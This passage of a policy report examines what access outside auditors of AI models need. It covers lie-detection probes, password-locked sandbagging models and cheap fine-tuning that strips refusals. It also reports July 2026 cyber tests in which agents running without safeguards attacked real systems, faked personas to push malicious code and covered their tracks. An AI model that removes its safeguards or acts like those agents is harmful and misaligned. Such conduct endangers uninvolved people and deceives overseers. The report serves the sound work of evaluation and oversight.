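| Weights in the auditor | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness audit, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough to use them, and a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor that can see the outputs already has the right kind of information and mostly needs more of it.

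The second audit tries to detect a developer who cheats. Suppose an auditor asks how a lending model treats one applicant, and the developer returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the loan. An auditor who saw only "approve" or "reject" scored 0.50 on AUROC, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the auditor's size. Giving the auditor the logit as well raised the average score by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably retains traces of which applicant the model processed. Nothing worked without this added access, but even with it the average reached only about 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

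The third audit used replies to questions about whether a statement was true. In some cases, a system prompt that the auditor couldn't see had told the model to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

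The benefit also varied between models. Using only the reply's text, auditors scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers kept improving their scores. A rule that sets the same access for every model could therefore give auditors too little for some models and more than necessary for others.

The auditors scored well only on the kind of lie they had trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. When models facing a harmful request lied by choosing a wrong answer, auditors of Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. For auditors with access to hidden layers, extra training transcripts usually lowered scores slightly on unfamiliar kinds of lie, perhaps because the auditors learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of deception itself. This weakens the case for using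 activations as a general lie detector, since a real auditor won't know in advance how a model might lie.

The fairness and manipulation results are less certain to carry over to frontier models, because the classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers.

### Whether read-only access could work

Charnock and colleagues would give auditors full activations only at AL3, together with gradients. A separate read-only level would let auditors use most of the tools above while blocking the direct attack on refusals. It would also fit the RUSI matrix, which rates changing internals as more dangerous overall than reading them. Read-only access would still help a thief, because the length of an activation reveals the model's width, which OpenAI has kept secret for some of its models.

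Someone who can read both the last activations and the logits can also calculate the last layer's weights exactly. In the five-token model from the discussion of log-probabilities, the hidden vectors for prompts 1 and 2 were (1, 2) and (3, 1), and token C's logits were 3 and 4. If C's weights are a and b, then a + 2b = 3 and 3a + b = 4, which gives a = 1 and b = 1. The same method works on a real model, but it takes thousands of equations for each token.

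Activations could also guide a search for jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes work partly by suppressing the refusal direction. An attacker could try random changes to a prompt and keep those that reduce the activations' component along that direction, without gradients or permission to modify the model's internals. This is an inference from experiments on open models, and nobody is known to have used an auditor's access this way.

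It is also uncertain how much auditors could achieve with read-only access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested something similar at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It could prompt the models and read their activations, but could not use gradients or training. It judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly accusing all three honest ones.

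Detectors that read the activations for signs of deception flagged one of the guilty models, but quirks such as double negatives also set them off. Taylor and colleagues attribute the team's failure mostly to its reliance on transcripts and prompts. When the rules later allowed training as well, the team still got only two of the five right, so its failure had more to do with the methods of the time than with the limit on access.

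Read-only access also isn't always enough for an auditor to build the more powerful reading tools. The tool that describes activations in words consists of two modified copies of the model, so building it requires access to the weights. The developer could build it and let auditors use it, but the auditors would then depend on the developer for an honest translation.

A narrower version of read-only access would be safer. In the lie-detection audit, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers per layer. A developer could return only these summaries, which would hide the model's width and deny a thief the exact values needed to calculate the last layer. An auditor could still train a lie detector on the summaries, but couldn't use them to find the token at which a model's plan changed.

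## Fine-tuning: measuring the worst case and removing safety training

Activations can suggest that a model is holding something back, but to measure how well it can do a task, an auditor has to get it to do the task. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refuses to use it, or that nobody has found the right prompt. A little fine-tuning helps show whether the model already has the skill, because such brief training can't teach a new one, as with the models that had supposedly unlearned biology.

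### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this on models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained a strong model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to try to recover the good answers without the password.

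In programming and mathematics, a single worked solution often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. A program gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from, while the answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise.

Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. An auditor might therefore be able to test for dangerous knowledge with harmless demonstrations, which are safer to store and share. But demonstrations from subjects that the researchers had not locked had little effect, so this would only work if the model was also hiding its ability in the harmless subject.

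The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own performance with the password, however many solutions it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and they think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

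An auditor who can't write good solutions may still be able to recognise them and reward the model for each correct answer. This often worked, but the model must already succeed occasionally. If a locked model solves one problem in 100, a batch of 640 attempts contains about six successes to learn from. The method did badly in mathematics because the weak model that the locked one imitated hardly ever got a problem right. Auditors would face the same difficulty with a model that hid abilities beyond those of any human expert.

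A model that hides an ability for its own reasons may also be harder to unlock than one with a simple password. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide their ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models whose developers had deliberately hardened them against fine-tuning. In AISI's sandbagging game, being allowed to train the models hardly helped the auditors.

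### The same calculation as an attack

An auditor checking whether a model can write malware could fine-tune it on the same examples, with the same loss, as a criminal who wants the malware. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples through OpenAI's public service. Ten examples, costing less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. They also fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, for which training on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. The table shows how many of 330 prohibited requests got an answer that GPT-4 gave the highest score for harm.

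| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The last two rows matter to honest users because Alpaca and Dolly are popular datasets with no harmful purpose. A company that trained a model to tutor schoolchildren could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. An auditor who trained it on chemistry problems could do the same, and tests of the tuned copy would then not reliably show how well the original's safeguards work.

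Larger models were no safer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to cut the model's refusals of 783 harmful questions from 95 to 0.6 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test rose from 62 to 63 per cent. The drop in refusals somewhat overstates what fine-tuning adds, because a simple jailbreak had already reduced refusals by Llama 2-Chat models to between 35 and 55 per cent on another set of questions.

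The method, LoRA, needs few computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, they hold 65,536 between them, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

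*Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. This produced a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama. The cost isn't quite comparable with the $200, which also paid for writing the training data and for work on several models.

Auditors now have ready-made tools for the same job. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) strips the safeguards from open-weight models to measure how dangerous the models are without them. It includes training data made up of 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

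### Defences of commercial services

When someone fine-tunes a closed model, the developer runs the training and keeps the tuned copy. But as *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains, the developer doesn't repeat its expensive safety training afterwards, so it relies on the tuned model still refusing harmful requests. Developers can reduce the risk by screening the uploaded data, mixing in examples of refusals, testing the tuned model and limiting who may use the service.

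Screening depends on the filter's quality. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues used, while GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the top score for harm. Attackers can also evade screening, and *Trojan-Speak* (2026) shows similar weaknesses in safety classifiers. Even a perfect filter would require the provider to inspect its customers' data, including any test material an auditor uploads.

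Adding refusals to the training data helped more. With 100 refusals alongside the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 23.0 per cent of the time instead of 91.8 per cent, still far above the original 1.8 per cent.

Testing a model after fine-tuning detects damage to its safety training from any source, including fine-tuning on harmless data. But an attacker can evade this test by building a model that, like a password-locked model, behaves well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Qi and colleagues made one that gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests and 63.3 per cent of requests containing the trigger.

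OpenAI's defences seem to have improved by 2025. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. The open models complied with many more unsafe requests afterwards, but the tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer on average than the original. According to OpenAI's log, the company spent about 13 minutes testing a new model against its usage policies before enabling it. The tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini still produced a few abusive answers of a kind the original had not, so a low rate of compliance didn't rule out serious failures.

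The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's safeguards had acted during training or when they queried the model. This would be a serious problem in a worst-case audit, which tries to measure what a model can do without its refusals. If the service restores those refusals, the result reflects the service's defences more than the model's abilities.

The defences can also catch legitimate testers. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in their safety test, and they finished the experiment without those questions. They worked at Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so even a government-backed evaluation got no special treatment by default.

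Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained the same open model on the same data with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. An auditor who does only one training run per model could easily mistake such variation for a real difference between two models.

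A developer could exempt a vetted auditor from the usual filters, fine-tune a separate copy of the model and delete it after the audit. A thief with the auditor's login could then use that copy only until the developer noticed. Some information might still leak, since the reported training loss can be used in place of gradients. Charnock and colleagues also warn that combining fine-tuning with access to safety classifiers would let an evaluator learn how to bypass the classifiers. No known attack has used an auditor's fine-tuning access, but the experiments on public services leave little doubt that one could work.

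### Which models outsiders can still tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform, according to its deprecation schedule. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January, along with the models they are based on. After that, outsiders won't be able to repeat the Canadian experiment on GPT-4o-mini.

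The platform already lacked OpenAI's best models. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only GPT-4.1 variants could be trained on examples, and only o4-mini with rewards. The schedule gives no reason for the closure, so the closure isn't evidence that misuse had become a problem.

Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning of Gemini. In the thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer complained that no third-generation model could be fine-tuned. By June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older 2.5 series as available. Despite the headline, the only Pro model listed was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

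Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to the software company Tessl, but the newest versions may not be included. In March 2026, *Trojan-Speak* reported that the most capable models were not yet available for unrestricted fine-tuning. There is no good evidence that any of the three companies has since offered the public unrestricted fine-tuning of its strongest model.

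OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning removes a route for attackers, but auditors will have to negotiate for access that any customer could once buy, as with log-probabilities. The closure also removes one of the precedents for AL2.

### OpenAI's own worst-case test

A developer can also do the dangerous training itself and let outsiders check the method. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone could retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the process malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

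The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another on 264 security puzzles. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

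| Test | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of 20%; the released model scores about zero because it refuses |
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and the expert baseline |
| Professional-level security puzzles | Three points below o3 |
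| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The first row shows why OpenAI needed to fine-tune. The released model would have scored near zero on questions that it could answer better than the expert baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Training on security puzzles helped very little, partly because the model had never refused them and its failures came mostly from poor planning and clumsy tool use.

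Wallace and colleagues concede that a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their datasets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could also keep retrying. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws but would be hard to hide on someone else's network.

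They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which they did not fine-tune. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous, but they still found only a small increase in biological risk over what was already public. According to the model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

### What METR could check

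OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it stood to benefit if the training didn't work too well. It asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model (METR, 2025). They could also question the researchers in a session that, according to OpenAI, lasted an hour.

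This let METR find faults in the design without running any training. In earlier tests, o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, so it was especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models and added suitable training data. It also published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, which helps readers distinguish refusals from inability.

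OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It counted nine of METR's 17 among them, but METR's table adds up to eight, apparently because METR considers one only partly addressed.

The review was narrow in scope. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. A review of documents also could not confirm that OpenAI had run the training as described, or that another team would not have got better performance from the model. The transcripts came from a different model, so they could show that the method worked in principle but not how well it had worked on gpt-oss.

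SecureBio filled some of this gap by testing the fine-tuned model itself. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found it generally stronger than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3. Together, the two reviews let outsiders examine both the fine-tuning method and the resulting model, while OpenAI kept the dangerous weights. A leak of the transcripts or the data descriptions could still have helped an attacker, though much less than a leak of the tuned model. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, anyone with enough money could try to beat OpenAI's fine-tuning result, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model. Outsiders wouldn't be able to make even this late check on a closed model.

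The biggest gap was in the standard for a dangerous result. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were sound, but not whether the thresholds were sensible.

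A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to how the early draft differed from the published paper, saying that drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. The deleted passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. Readers know that the draft and the final paper differed on this point, but not whether OpenAI had removed something from the draft.

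## Safeguards switched off: the cyber tests of July 2026

Getting past a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes a lot of work. A developer can spare the auditor that work by supplying a helpful-only model or by switching off the safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations that tested its models for cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also had outside experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice.

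Auditors want this access because safeguards hide a model's ability, and can hide nearly all of it in a long task. Suppose an attack on a simulated network takes 50 steps, and a classifier has a one in ten chance of blocking each step, which ends the run. Even a model that never made a mistake would finish only about 0.5 per cent of its runs (0.9 to the power of 50). An attacker who later found a way around the classifier would immediately have the model's full ability.

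Unlike a helpful-only model, a model with its classifiers off still has its safety training, including whatever its developer taught it about staying within instructions. The evaluators in the tests that went wrong in July 2026 relied on that training more than they realised.

### Three days at AISI

AISI began its test on 25 July. It wanted to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or models practise attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model worked as an agent, running commands on its own over many steps. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

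According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt told the agents to act as security experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of data known as the flag. It listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI adds that it had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping) because earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents misbehaved, since they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

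The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most were part of one attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

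One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token from another developer's agent and opened accounts with outside services. It also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, but the server didn't work.

The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public opened it, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

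On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had started up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, the day before AISI published its report. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

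AISI stressed that the tested configurations were not commercially available. The Mythos 5 test was still closer to real use than that suggests, because, as iTnews points out, Anthropic's invited customers also get the model without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

### A fictional target with a real name

On 29 July, the security company Irregular told OpenAI about a different failure. Irregular had meant to run its test offline and had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. An OpenAI model attacked the real website through a basic security flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's data and paused the evaluations.

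Claude models had done similar things in tests built by a partner that Anthropic doesn't name. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which the partner told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Irregular had told OpenAI that other developers' models were involved in related incidents in the same test environment, so Irregular was probably Anthropic's partner in at least some of these cases.

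| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
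| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised this was wrong |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |

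These incidents did more damage than AISI's, although only AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. They were also harder to find. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic found it in August, while staff were assembling material for METR's independent investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

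### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

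In October, AISI reached a similar diagnosis of its own incident. When an agent's record of a task grows too long, the agent writes itself a summary to work from. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack on the open-source project and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation.

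With about four additions, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked every time. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. An auditor who had only questioned the model would have wrongly concluded that it would not attack. Five other models showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

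Some of Mythos 5's reasoning was plainly bad. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 types of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely confused would presumably have made some mistakes that favoured the maintainer being real.

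They then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
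| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable version might overcome the obstacles. The newer Claude models' low scores are also less reassuring, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

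Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's findings. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic's September assessment had favoured training and gave some evidence for it. Biased reasoning had declined across successive models, and adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it on a test that the training did not include.

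Järviniemi and colleagues thought they could not tell whether the improvement came from better alignment or better detection of tests, and their caution seems right for now. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, far more often than in AISI's scenarios. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the test. Anthropic sells these models and benefits if the problem looks solved. AISI has some interest in blaming the model instead of its own set-up, but it published its mistakes in detail.

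The October assessments also made the behaviour look worse than the September one had. Anthropic had taken some comfort that Claude never hid its actions or tried to work with other agents in the company's four incidents, but Mythos 5 did both at AISI. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's new verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

### Harm without an attacker

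The auditors in these cases acted in good faith, and nobody stole a login or copied a model. They sent prompts to models with the classifiers off, which falls within AL1, the lowest of the proposed access levels. The RUSI matrix also ranks querying among the least dangerous types of access. Those ratings concern what a person could do with the model, but here the danger depended on what the evaluators had connected the model to. Staff vetting, confidentiality agreements and secure storage would not have protected the software maintainer or the company that lost its records.

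Switching off the classifiers left outsiders less protected. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Switching classifiers off lets an auditor measure a model's full ability, but something in the test environment must then protect outsiders while the test runs. UK AISI writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

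Monitoring can provide part of that replacement if it doesn't rely on the model's account of what is happening. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably. AISI's alarm had come from network traffic, which the agent's beliefs about its surroundings could not affect.

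AISI had a sensible reason to allow internet access, since a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. But AISI could have supplied the tools from local copies or a list of approved sites. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

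A better defence of the open connection is that it revealed behaviour nobody had seen so clearly before. Simulations can reproduce that behaviour safely, but models may detect that they are in one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent attack rate hard to interpret. Auditors who keep agents offline will therefore learn less about how a model behaves when it takes its situation to be real. That loss matters, but the people who bore the risk in July had not agreed to take part, and limited connections with live monitoring would have preserved much of the realism.

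Some commentators suspected that developers and safety advocates wanted to produce "rogue" AI, either to win regulation that would hurt open-source rivals or to advertise how powerful the models were. Security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the details support him, since a forgotten network setting and a badly chosen name are ordinary security failures.

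### New terms for testing

Before these incidents, OpenAI required strict security for sensitive access, but the contract excerpts it published in 2025 dealt with confidentiality and the right to publish. In August 2026 it announced a review of its outside testing, covering how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents. OpenAI said the incidents, like the separate Hugging Face breach that summer, pointed to a need for stronger security. Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment, and OpenAI planned to take part.

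Anthropic now requires partners to meet set conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release checks now include a test in which a misconfigured challenge cannot be solved within the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

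UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and staff have to justify using it.

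AISI kept its access to models without classifiers after the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues ran all their models without classifiers, including the newer Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and could read the models' full reasoning. They used a simulator with no internet connection.

Access before release is less certain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). METR did test the model before release. It had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, half the time proposed for AL1, and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either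 company.

Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the US government to widen access. Washington had also temporarily banned exports of the previous generation that summer. This suggests that the restriction was due more to American policy than to AISI's handling of the July test. The British government said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI's pre-release access as under threat and notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

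## Vetted access and two leaks

Vetting restricts who can use a model, while limits on gradients or log-probabilities restrict what users can do with it. Vetting suits cases where an honest user and a criminal would send the same prompt, because a filter that reads only the prompt has to block both or neither. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them.

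Filters that block both attackers and defenders can hinder the response to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that the people responding to the Hugging Face breach couldn't use frontier models.

A developer that vets its users checks who they are, asks what they want access for, monitors whether they keep to that purpose, and ends access when they no longer need it or qualify for it.

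### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. The programme is for people who defend computer systems, while auditors of AI models usually negotiate their own terms. But an auditor who wants to measure a model's hacking ability also needs a model that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI has published its conditions for access in unusual detail.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers differed between levels of access in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in some web software and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For approved users, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused to run the exploit against a live target. Only selected defenders of critical infrastructure could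 use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which built the live attack and tested it on a local server.

In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the filters that screen cyber requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red added models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these with its filters on and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent.

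Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still made it refuse. An auditor given a model with its classifiers off could have the same problem.

By late November, the tiers covered these models:

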